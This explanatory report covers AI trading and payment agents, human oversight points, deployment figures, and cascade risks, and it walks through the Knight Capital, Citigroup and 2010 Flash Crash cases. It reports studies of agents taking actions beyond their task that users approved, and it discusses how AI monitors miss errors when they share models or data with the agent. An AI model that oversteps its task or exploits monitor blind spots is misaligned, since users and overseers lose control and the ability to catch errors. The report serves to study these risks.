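# AI agents that trade and pay: speed, coupling and cascade risks in financial markets

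## How automated financial decisions are carried out, and where people can step in

An AI agent plans and takes a chain of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. Agents that trade and pay place orders in financial markets, send payments or change credit limits, while a person approves few or none of the individual steps. Actuation is the step at which a decision takes effect in the financial system, for example when a program sends an order or a payment. A bad order moves money at once and often changes a price that other people and programs respond to, whereas a bad forecast in a research note has no effect until somebody acts on it.

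Automated trading is much older than today's AI. Many firms already leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a British industry body that writes conduct standards for wholesale markets. AI widens the range of decisions a program can make, and it gives trading programs to people who could never have written one. The concern is that many of these systems together could cause a crash, a bank run or a payment failure, even if each one does what its owner told it to do.

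### One stock order, from decision to settlement

Suppose an agent that manages a savings account decides to sell 1,500 shares of a company. If a person has to approve the order first, they can refuse it at no cost.

The order then goes to a broker, a firm with access to the exchange. The broker's computers check it against preset limits: a price collar, which blocks orders too far from the current price; a maximum order size; and a cap on the total position. FMSB stresses that these controls sit outside the AI part of a trading system, so that they limit the damage a faulty model can do. People choose the limits in advance, and nobody reviews an order that passes, though staff may review one that fails.

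A routing program picks an exchange, where the order meets the order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell sorted by price. Many of those offers come from market makers, firms that quote a buying price and a slightly higher selling price throughout the day and earn the difference. Say the book holds bids for 400 shares at $49.98, 600 at $49.95 and 1,000 at $49.90. An order to sell 1,500 shares at once uses up the first two bids and half of the third. The seller gets about $49.94 a share on average, and the best remaining bid is eight cents lower than before. That drop is the order's price impact. Liquidity in a market is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much: with bids for 10,000 shares at $49.98, the same sale would have left the price where it was. (For a bank, liquidity means having the money to pay what is due now.)

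The seller could instead have asked for at least $50.10. That order would wait in the order book, and the seller could cancel it at any time before it was matched with a buyer. The exchange's computer pairs buy and sell orders, best price first. Each trade binds both sides, and neither the seller nor the broker can take it back. Exchange staff can still halt trading in the share, which prevents further matches, and they can annul trades at plainly erroneous prices.

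Next, a clearing house becomes the counterparty to both sides of the trade, so neither depends on the other's solvency. It requires margin, which is collateral against possible losses. Brokers also require margin from customers who trade with borrowed money. These customers' leverage is the ratio of the assets they hold to their own money. A trader who puts up $100 and borrows $300 to buy $400 of shares has a leverage of four, and loses $40 of that $100 if the shares fall 10%. The broker may then ask for more margin and, if none arrives, sell the shares without the trader's consent.

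In the United States, settlement, the exchange of shares for cash, takes place one business day after the trade. Staff can prevent a mistaken trade only before the orders are matched. If they discover the mistake between matching and settlement, they can try to repair the damage by arranging an opposite trade at whatever price the market then offers.

### One instant payment

An instant payment goes through a similar sequence in seconds. The payer, or the payer's agent, instructs a bank. The bank's software checks the payer's identity and balance, looks for signs of fraud and compares the names with sanctions lists. A message then goes through the payment system to the payee's bank, which either rejects the payment or accepts it and credits the money. The euro area's instant scheme allows ten seconds for all of this, at any hour of any day.

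A person can stop a payment at the start by not giving the instruction. After that, the bank's software can refuse a suspicious payment or, in some countries, hold it for an employee to examine. Once the payee has the money, the payer can only ask for it back. Card payments give people more chances to step in, because the shop gets its approval within seconds but the banks move the money later, and the cardholder can dispute the charge.

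### Four kinds of automated decision-maker

The programs that send these orders and payments differ in how much they decide and how fast. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Kind | What it decides | Time for one decision | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule execution algorithm | How to split and time an order that someone has already chosen | Milliseconds, repeated over minutes or hours | Rules that programmers wrote |
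| High-frequency trader | Which prices to quote and which trades to take for the firm's own account | Microseconds to milliseconds | Rules and statistical models that the firm's staff tune |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) system | Quotes, order sizes or timing, within a task that developers set | Milliseconds, once trained | Trial and error, in which the system learns the actions that bring the most reward |
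| LLM agent | What to buy, sell or pay for, and how much | Seconds to minutes | A large language model, trained on text, plus written instructions |

A common execution algorithm aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). It splits a large order into pieces and sends more of them when the market is busy, so that the order's average price ends up near that of the whole market. Its designers can say in advance what it will do, but designers who use reinforcement learning (RL) can say only what the algorithm is rewarded for. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, a risk overview from the Dutch markets regulator, therefore lists harm from self-learning algorithms among the risks of the execution stage.

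In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish LLM agents from conventional machine-learning models in finance. A conventional model predicts a price or a return, and the decision to trade happens elsewhere. An LLM agent runs a loop: it takes in prices and news, stores past experience, reasons its way to a decision, sends an order and adjusts to the result. Research on complete loops is still young. Of the studies surveyed, 80 covered systems that produced tradable actions and tested them on historical data, in a simulation or in live trading.

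One trade can involve several of these kinds of system. FMSB describes a currency dealer whose LLMs turn news and central bank documents into signals. Other models then forecast prices and estimate risk and price impact. RL and other adaptive algorithms choose how to execute trades and which way to shift client prices, and automated limits check every trade before it goes out. The dealer keeps the LLMs several steps away from the market because they are too slow. Speed matters much less to a household that rebalances its savings once a week, and LLM agents with direct power to trade have appeared first among retail customers.

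### What people do around the machine

A person can have four roles in an automated action: approving it beforehand, monitoring it as it happens, having the power to stop it, and answering for the outcome afterwards to a regulator, a court or an employer. An arrangement that requires prior approval is usually called a human in the loop. A human on the loop monitors the actions and can stop them, for example with a kill switch, a control that cancels a system's open orders and keeps it from sending more.

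Large firms spread these roles over several people. For an autonomous market-making agent, FMSB wants one named person to own the code and another to oversee its use and risk. It says people with such responsibility need alerts, performance measures and the means to intervene.

Robinhood, an American retail broker, leaves nearly all responsibility for customers' AI agents to the customers themselves. When it opened its accounts to these outside agents on 27 May 2026, it promised a notification for every trade, a live feed of the agent's activity and a button to disconnect the agent (Robinhood, 2026). In the same announcement, it warned that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", said it does not supervise or monitor the agents, and assigned all risk from their orders to the customer.

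A meaningful human boundary is a point where a person has the information, time and authority to prevent or stop an action. A notification that arrives after a trade is matched comes too late to prevent that trade, though it may be early enough to prevent the next one. A junior employee who sees a program going wrong but must find a manager before stopping it lacks authority. Someone approving their hundredth order of the morning has the authority and perhaps the time to stop it, but may know only its size. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech on AI and financial stability, that it is probably unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action.

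### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

Professional trading firms said they were keeping autonomous AI away from the market itself. In the same speech, on 30 June, Breeden said they used it mostly for lower-risk work such as research, and that this could change quickly. Breeden relied on the FMSB's February review, so the speech and the review count as one source, based on discussions with the FMSB's own members. Those members reported using AI mainly in small modules of larger systems, with no fully autonomous trading and no known use of generative AI in direct trading.

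*AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, covers 728 survey responses that ESMA and national authorities collected in the third quarter of 2025. Firms reported 836 uses of AI, nearly half of them still in development or experimentation. Ten were for algorithmic trading and three for high-frequency trading. Agents made up 17% of all uses, mostly for internal work, and firms classed 5% as running with the human out of the loop.

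The sample is a poor guide to the fastest markets, though. At least 63% of the respondents had fewer than 50 staff, and only eight were based in the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's biggest electronic trading firms. Secrecy also limits the evidence. In *FILS US 2026*, a preview of a bond-market conference in Boston, Barnes reported that live use in core trading remained limited, but that the panels might show only the more conservative end of what firms were building.

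Retail brokers moved faster and did so publicly. The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, when the company had 27.7 million customers. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported more than 150,000 agent accounts and said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account each day, but the tools include market data, so the figure does not show how many orders the agents sent.

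Robinhood announced agents inside its own app on the same day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described the product as open to millions of users, with a choice between OpenAI and Anthropic models. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off. Robinhood also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent can carry out overnight. A customer who is asleep still has the authority to stop a trade, but lacks the information and time to do so.

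The sums in agent accounts were still tiny. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's late-October earnings call, gives just over $250 million in these accounts, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform. That is roughly 0.06%, or around $1,700 for each of the 150,000 accounts. This much money could disturb trading in a thinly traded share, but probably not a whole market.

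Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* names the brokers Webull, Public.com and eToro, and the crypto exchange Coinbase, as other companies with services related to Robinhood's. It notes that older brokers such as Schwab were missing from the list.

As Breeden said in June, agents had mostly recommended purchases and left people to pay, but technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate payment. Some products already let agents pay. Robinhood's agent credit card lets an agent buy things within a spending limit, and the customer chooses whether to approve each purchase. The payment firms Stripe and Ramp also offered virtual cards for agents, and Visa and Mastercard had added processing and security services for them, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. None of these sources reports how much money agents spent.

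### Why a cascade needs no malfunction

These systems affect one another because they trade in the same markets. Coupling is any link through which one participant's action forces or prompts others to act, and the most common link is a share's price. Suppose a fund sells shares to stay within a loss limit it promised its investors. The price drops, so a leveraged trader has to find more margin and sells as well. A market maker that has been buying from both now holds shares that are losing value, so it lowers its bids or withdraws them. The next sale therefore moves the price more than the first did, which may push another fund to its limit.

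A chain like this is a cascade, in which each participant's reaction triggers further reactions until the total effect far exceeds the first shock. The standard example is the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars of share value. Nobody in the chain above made a mistake. The fund kept its promise, the trader met a legal obligation and the market maker protected its own solvency. If any one of them had held on alone, it would have taken a loss without stopping the fall.

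FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two dealers independently use reinforcement learning agents to make markets in the bonds of mid-sized companies. Because the agents learn from similar signals, both may withdraw at the same moment, making prices jump. This is herding, in which many participants take the same action at about the same time, and it doesn't require the agents to communicate. A single agent can also amplify a price move that its own orders caused, if it treats the move as new information and trades further in the same direction.

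In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reproduced a crash in a simulated market the size of the one in 2010, in which the price fell 9.2%. When they added 400 agents driven by a language model that sells when prices fall, the drop deepened to 17.3%. The experiment involved no attacker or false news. The percentages depend on the simulation's design, but selling into a fall is an ordinary way to limit losses, and many human investors do it.

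This makes human oversight harder, because each of the four roles is tied to a particular firm or customer. A supervisor at either of FMSB's two dealers would see an agent cutting its risk in a falling market, as intended, and would have little reason to stop it.

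## Speed: whether a person can intervene in time

Even a supervisor who does see a reason to stop a program needs time to act, and the program keeps trading in the meantime.

### What a delay costs

The loss before a stop equals the rate of loss multiplied by the total response time:

loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a trading system is losing $10 million a minute. If its supervisor notices the problem in 10 seconds, decides what to do in 15 and halts the system in 5, the response takes 30 seconds and the firm loses $5 million. If the same steps take 12 minutes, 6 minutes and 2 minutes, the firm loses $200 million over 20 minutes.

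This assumes the firm loses money at a constant rate. In a cascade the rate rises, because other traders react to the price and make the firm's position worse. If losses started at $10 million a minute and the rate doubled every five minutes, the 20-minute response would cost about $1.1 billion, while the 30-second response would still cost about $5 million.

The formula also leaves out what happens after the halt, when the firm has to sell whatever the system bought. The formula stops mattering once an automatic limit takes over. A system that can lose only $2 million before its own controls block it reaches that limit in 12 seconds, so the system loses the same amount whether a supervisor needs 30 seconds or 20 minutes to intervene.

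Regulators have published detailed timelines of two failures, which provide real times for the formula. Both failures involved conventional software, not AI agents.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator (the SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

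In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was complete, and had not retested the function. While installing the new code, a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did.

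The new code went into use on 1 August. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not intended these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the open, the eighth server kept sending small orders because nothing was counting the shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

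At the open, Knight's senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account the firm used partly for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

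Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. While trying to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers then ran Power Peg as well.

When the orders stopped, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The final loss averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, but nobody measured the rate at the time. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

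Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing it. The SEC found that technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They could have disconnected it after five minutes and looked for the fault afterwards, which would have limited the loss to about $50 million if losses accumulated at the average rate. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no such control.

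### Citigroup, May 2022

At Citigroup's London trading arm, a person approved the faulty order before any of it reached the market. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, and each published its own account in a *Final Notice* (2024).

On the morning of 2 May, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value, which created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

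To confirm the size, the trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have been the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was down and the software used minus one as the price, so the screen showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true total.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with the top 18 visible. The trader could have cancelled everything but instead, without scrolling down, overrode all the warnings that allowed it. A warning further down about the basket's total value contained no figure, because the index price was missing there too. The trader then clicked OK in a last window, which showed that the orders remaining after some automatic blocks were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

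A VWAP algorithm began selling at 8:56:40 and was scheduled to continue for the rest of the day. Within six seconds, the trading system raised 284 alerts about very large orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. While the market fell, that desk's staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. Another monitoring team used software that, according to the PRA, filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team reported the problem by e-mail at 9:31.

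By then the trader had found the error by accident. At 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked another part of the deal, the trader expected to see a holding of about $1.1 billion and instead saw a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. A broad European index had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the fall coincided with the order but does not say how much of it the order caused.

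Noticing took more than ten of the nearly 14 minutes, and deciding and halting took three and a half. Automatic controls did much better than the people, blocking or suspending about 94% of the basket by value. A block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it, and Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
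| Information | Failed: staff did not act on 97 e-mails, and the monitoring screen left out the limits | Partly failed: one figure was false and the key warning was blank, but the last window gave a value in the hundreds of billions |
| Time | Enough to cut the connection, too little to find the fault first | Enough before the trader clicked OK; afterwards, ten minutes passed before anyone noticed |
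| Authority | Unclear: no procedure covered when to disconnect | Too broad: one trader could override hundreds of warnings alone |

### Whether people check what they approve

The trader at Citigroup had the means to catch the mistake but accepted the figure on the screen without checking it. The tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked is called automation bias. Approval fatigue is the loss of care that sets in when requests for approval pile up. AI agents make both more likely to matter because they can produce requests much faster than a person can read them. If an agent proposes 1,000 orders during New York's six-and-a-half-hour trading day, a reviewer who does nothing else has about 23 seconds for each.

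Recent research on this has mostly looked at AI assistants and coding agents, so it bears on trading only by analogy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents tried to do more than their task called for. Some participants wrote rules in advance that let certain actions run automatically and reserved others for a decision at the time. The experiment compared them with people using two other designs, including an ordinary human in the loop. The rule-writers saw fewer requests about overreaching actions but approved more of them, and had weaker protection as a result. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133, or 90%.

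Only the difference from the ordinary human-in-the-loop setup remained significant after statistical correction. The comparison is also imperfect, because people in the rule-writing group got requests only about actions they had earlier reserved for themselves. Some participants may also have judged an extra action harmless and approved it deliberately. Still, the result counts against the idea that an agent is safe as long as it has to ask for approval.

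*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative; for instance, it showed a command but not how the command would affect the files. Some reports fall into both groups. Incident reports leave out cases where a user read the request and refused it, so these numbers can't measure how often review works.

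Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. So if a bank's staff approve 99% of an agent's payments, the agent may still be right less than 99% of the time.

Reading an action carefully is not always enough to judge it because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, each of fifty small sales can look harmless to someone who does not know that together they empty a pension account.

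One remedy is for agents to ask people for permission less often. Coding agents can work inside a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do little damage, and ask only when they need to leave it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that this cut permission requests in its coding tool by 84%. That figure does not measure errors. The approach is hard to copy in finance, because a live order has to leave the sandbox to take effect.

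Financial regulators prefer to require human approval only for riskier actions. In draft guidance in June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter, suggested that firms require one or two people to approve an agent's transactions above a certain value. It also advised firms to investigate staff who approve everything. In the final version, the FSB recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

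If Citigroup had required two approvals, a second person would have seen the $196 billion figure. A threshold for single orders would not have helped at Knight, where the average trade was only about 100 shares, so a trigger also has to count the running total.

The FSB draft adds that people need an incentive to intervene, as well as the ability and authority to do so. The Citigroup case makes it easy to see why. Someone whose bonus depends on completed trades, and who gets no credit for stopping bad ones, has a reason to keep clicking OK.

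### Would markets be calmer without people?

One argument for taking people out of the loop is that they panic and make mistakes, so markets might be safer without them. Bank runs and market crashes are much older than computers, and frightened people caused many of them. Both cases above lend the argument some support. At Citigroup, a typing error started the trouble, and a human decision to override the warnings let the error through. At Knight, staff trying to repair a fault on one server spread it to the others. A program can also keep to a long-term plan through a crash that would scare its owner into selling.

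But a program avoids panic selling only if its rules or training make it do so. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents that sold into a falling market nearly doubled the size of the crash, and in other simulations crashes were deeper when LLM agents reacted faster. Human slowness helps somewhat, because investors who take hours to hear the news, doubt it and decide don't all sell in the same minute, which gives buyers time to arrive.

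The argument also fails to distinguish the power to override a limit from the power to stop trading, though a firm can grant one without the other. Citigroup would have been better off if the trader had been unable to override a limit. But if the trader had been unable to stop trading, the algorithm would have had about $23 billion more in unsuspended orders to work through that day, and the only other warning was an e-mail that nobody answered for hours. It took a person who knew what the position should look like to see that it was wrong. Removing people from routine approvals therefore makes sense in some cases, but that is a poor reason to remove their power to stop trading.

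### AI that monitors AI

If people are too slow or too tired to watch an agent, another AI system could do it, an idea the Financial Stability Board (FSB) backs. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB accepted in its June draft that people cannot continuously follow every decision once agents become common. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The FSB calls it "AI-in-the-loop" when AI helps with the monitoring, for example by raising alerts that people then act on.

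An AI monitor does not lose concentration during routine work. It could have read Knight's 97 e-mails before the market opened, or noticed that Citigroup's 284 alerts all led back to one trader. EU trading rules already require firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, and software can do much of that work faster than staff. If a monitor could operate a kill switch itself and reacted within a second, it would limit the loss in the $10-million-a-minute example to about $170,000.

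That holds only for the failures the monitor catches. Suppose it catches 19 out of 20 within a second, and people need 20 minutes to deal with the one it misses. The average loss per failure is then about $10.2 million, nearly all of it from the missed case. Halving the number of misses would therefore halve the loss, while making the monitor ten times faster would save almost nothing.

A monitor is also likely to miss more of an agent's errors if it resembles the agent. Suppose a trading agent makes a serious error on one day in 100, and tests show that the monitor misses 5% of errors in general. If the two fail independently, an error goes unnoticed on one day in 2,000. If they share a model or a data source, the monitor might miss half of this agent's errors. An error would then go unnoticed on one day in 200, even though the monitor's test result would still be 5%.

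Citigroup's systems had a simple version of this weakness. The missing index price falsified the number the trader checked and blanked the warning that should have exposed the mistake. A firm can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor a different model and separate data, though models from different developers may still share much of their training data. Simple checks can be more independent. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, which can be done without AI.

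*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to asking the user was often an automatic LLM reviewer that users might have little or no control over. Retail customers who bear the risk of their agents' trades, as Robinhood's do, would find it hard to judge such a reviewer.

People can still do useful work at a slower stage. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose fraud system monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the article doesn't separate the agent's contribution from other causes. The analysts couldn't review 80 million signals a day, but they have time to consider each rule. However, they have to judge it without knowing every case it will apply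 to.

An AI monitor that only raises alerts leaves the decision to a person, and at Knight people were slow to decide. A monitor that can halt trading by itself avoids this delay but will sometimes halt a system that is working correctly. If that system is a market maker in a falling market, a false alarm removes bids just when sellers need them, and several dealers with similar monitors might withdraw together, like the two in FMSB's example.

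A monitor inside one firm, like a human supervisor, cannot observe other firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June discussion among members from banks, technology firms and other organisations, whose views are not Bank policy. The members warned that some errors could spread gradually across firms and become apparent only when someone compared the firms. They expected an outage at a shared provider to spread much faster, possibly within minutes.

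## How forced selling and vanishing liquidity turn a price fall into a crash

Trouble can also spread between firms that share no provider, through the prices of the assets they hold. How far it spreads depends on how much each price fall forces owners to sell and how far each sale moves the price.

### The arithmetic of forced selling

Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and a $90 million loan. Its leverage is 10, the most its lender allows. If the shares fall 1%, the fund has $99 million of shares and still owes $90 million, so its own money shrinks to $9 million and its leverage rises to 11. To get back to 10, it can hold only $90 million of shares, so it must sell $9 million worth, nine times what it lost.

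In general, each dollar lost lowers the permitted holdings by L dollars, where L is the leverage limit. The price fall has already taken away one of those dollars, and the fund has to sell the rest:

forced sale = (L − 1) × price fall × holdings

The sale then lowers the price again. If k is the fraction by which the price falls for each unit sold, a sale of size S lowers the price by kS. With holdings H, that forces a further sale of (L − 1) × kS × H. Dividing this by S gives the size of each round of selling relative to the one before:

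ratio = (L − 1) × k × H

Suppose that selling $9 million lowers the price by 0.5%. The fund loses another $450,000 on its remaining $90 million and must sell about $4 million more. The ratio of the new sale to the previous one is 0.45, so the sales shrink with each round. In a thinner market, where selling the same $9 million lowers the price by 1.5%, the ratio starts at 1.35 and the sales grow.

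| Round | Deeper market: price fall | Deeper market: forced sale | Thinner market: price fall | Thinner market: forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | $9.0m | 1.0% | $9.0m |
| 2 | 0.5% | $4.1m | 1.5% | $12.2m |
| 3 | 0.2% | $1.7m | 2.0% | $13.9m |
| 4 | 0.1% | $0.7m | 2.3% | $12.8m |

In the deeper market, the fund sells about $16 million in total and the price ends 1.9% lower. In the thinner one, it sells about $66 million, the price falls 11% and the fund loses nearly three-quarters of its own money. The sales shrink after the third round only because the fund has less left to sell. Without forced selling, the fund would have lost $1 million from the first fall.

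A loop can do a lot of damage even when its ratio is below 1. If the ratio stays constant at r, total sales are the first sale divided by (1 − r). Total sales are then 1.8 times the first sale at a ratio of 0.45 and ten times at 0.9.

Real funds usually have some slack. If the lender had allowed leverage of 12, the first fall would not have forced any sales. But H stands for the combined holdings of everyone under the same pressure. A hundred funds, each a hundredth of the size, would produce the same figures if they all had the same leverage limit, and none of them would look dangerous alone.

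The value of k also depends on time, because selling $9 million in a second moves the price much further than selling it over a day. An AI agent with a leverage limit would do the same arithmetic as a human manager, but it might sell sooner.

### Why market makers withdraw

A market maker can lose money between buying shares and reselling them. Suppose one is willing to risk $100,000 while it looks for a buyer. If prices typically move 0.1% in that time, it can hold $100 million of shares. If they start moving 0.2%, it can hold only $50 million.

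If every market maker halves its bids in this way, k roughly doubles. The fund in the deeper market then starts with a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.45 and ends up selling about $37 million in total instead of $16 million, even though neither the fund nor its lender has changed anything.

Market makers also worry that a seller has seen news before them and will take their bid before they can lower it. Fast price moves make this more likely. Market makers usually respond by bidding for smaller amounts, lowering their bids or not bidding at all. Many have no duty to keep bidding, and even those with one can often meet it with bids far below the current price.

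### How margin and risk limits tighten together

Many firms use volatility, a measure of how much prices have recently moved, to set limits on their risk. A common limit is on value at risk, the loss that a firm expects to exceed on only one day in 100. If volatility doubles, the value at risk of an unchanged position also doubles, and a firm already at its limit must sell half of its position.

One bad day can raise the volatility estimate considerably. A widely used method estimates variance, the square of volatility, by giving 94% of the weight to the previous estimate and 6% to the square of the latest day's price change. If estimated volatility was 1% a day and the price then falls 5%, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so the volatility estimate rises to about 1.56%. A firm at its limit then has to cut its position by 36%, even if it made money that day.

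Lenders and clearing houses use similar calculations to set margin. A 10% margin allows leverage of 10, while a 12.5% margin allows only 8. If the lender in the earlier example raised its margin to 12.5% after the 1% fall, the fund could hold only $72 million of shares and would have to sell $27 million instead of $9 million.

These calculations all use the same market prices, so the limits tighten at the same time at firms that have never dealt with each other. In calm periods they loosen together, so everyone can build larger positions. Each lender still has good reason to raise its margin, because otherwise it might bear the borrower's losses. Keeping margins higher in calm times would reduce the jump in margins later, but would make borrowing more expensive every day.

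Markets can absorb a lot of such selling. After conflict broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds amplified the moves in British government bonds by cutting their leverage, but trading continued to function, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The same report warned that hedge funds had sharply increased their leverage in shares. When AI-related shares fell after the US midterm elections in November, some hedge funds again amplified the fall by cutting leverage, but the effects on other markets were limited, according to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026).

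### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the three cascades described below, the automatic selling followed fixed rules, and nobody has shown that AI agents caused or worsened any of the three. The 2010 crash involved a fixed-rule execution algorithm and high-frequency traders, whose programs were fast but narrow. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, investigated it together in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues then examined every trade in the market where it began, which was for E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

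In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the derivatives regulator, recalled that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled investors all day and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

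High-frequency traders and other intermediaries were among the first buyers. The 16 fastest accounts usually did about a third of all trading in these futures, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and other market makers held at most 1,500. The fast traders therefore soon needed to sell what they had bought, and they resold about 2,000 contracts from 2:41 through 2:44. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.

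Much of the trading now consisted of fast traders passing contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up owning only about 200 more than before. The designers of the fund's algorithm had used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, so the algorithm sold faster when volume rose. Volume was a poor sign that afternoon because the fast traders were raising it without bringing in new buyers.

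By 2:45:28, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of that morning's level. The next trades would have fallen outside the futures exchange's set price range, so its software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then matched the waiting orders in an auction, and the price stopped falling.

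Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is wrong, so the pause probably helped by letting bids build up while no sale could lower the price. The E-mini then recovered, although the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

Individual shares fared worse. Arbitrageurs had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares or funds that tracked the same index, which spread the selling to the stock market. Many firms' trading programs then paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff had to decide whether to trust the data and continue. Some firms withdrew altogether. This human check worked as intended, but it removed bids when sellers needed them most.

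Sell orders kept arriving, including many retail stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. The normal bids were gone, so some sell orders were filled at one cent, against placeholder bids that market makers had posted only to satisfy a duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, and US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

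### What caused the Flash Crash

The official report blamed the crash on a large, badly designed sale in an already thin market. CNNMoney (2010) noted that the press had widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm had replied in May that perhaps 250 other investors were trading the same futures that day, and that it had not meant to disrupt the market.

The trading records partly support the official account. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. That was several times what the fast traders were willing to hold. But the algorithm sold roughly as many contracts after the pause as before it, and prices rose during the later sales. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of bids.

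Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's algorithm had only placed offers and waited for buyers, which would have put much less pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found that half of the algorithm's orders were offers left for buyers to accept and half sold at whatever price was available. They also argued that the usual link between the futures and the main fund tracking the index may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from supporting the price in the other. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that order flow in the hours before the crash was abnormal in a way that tends to drive market makers away.

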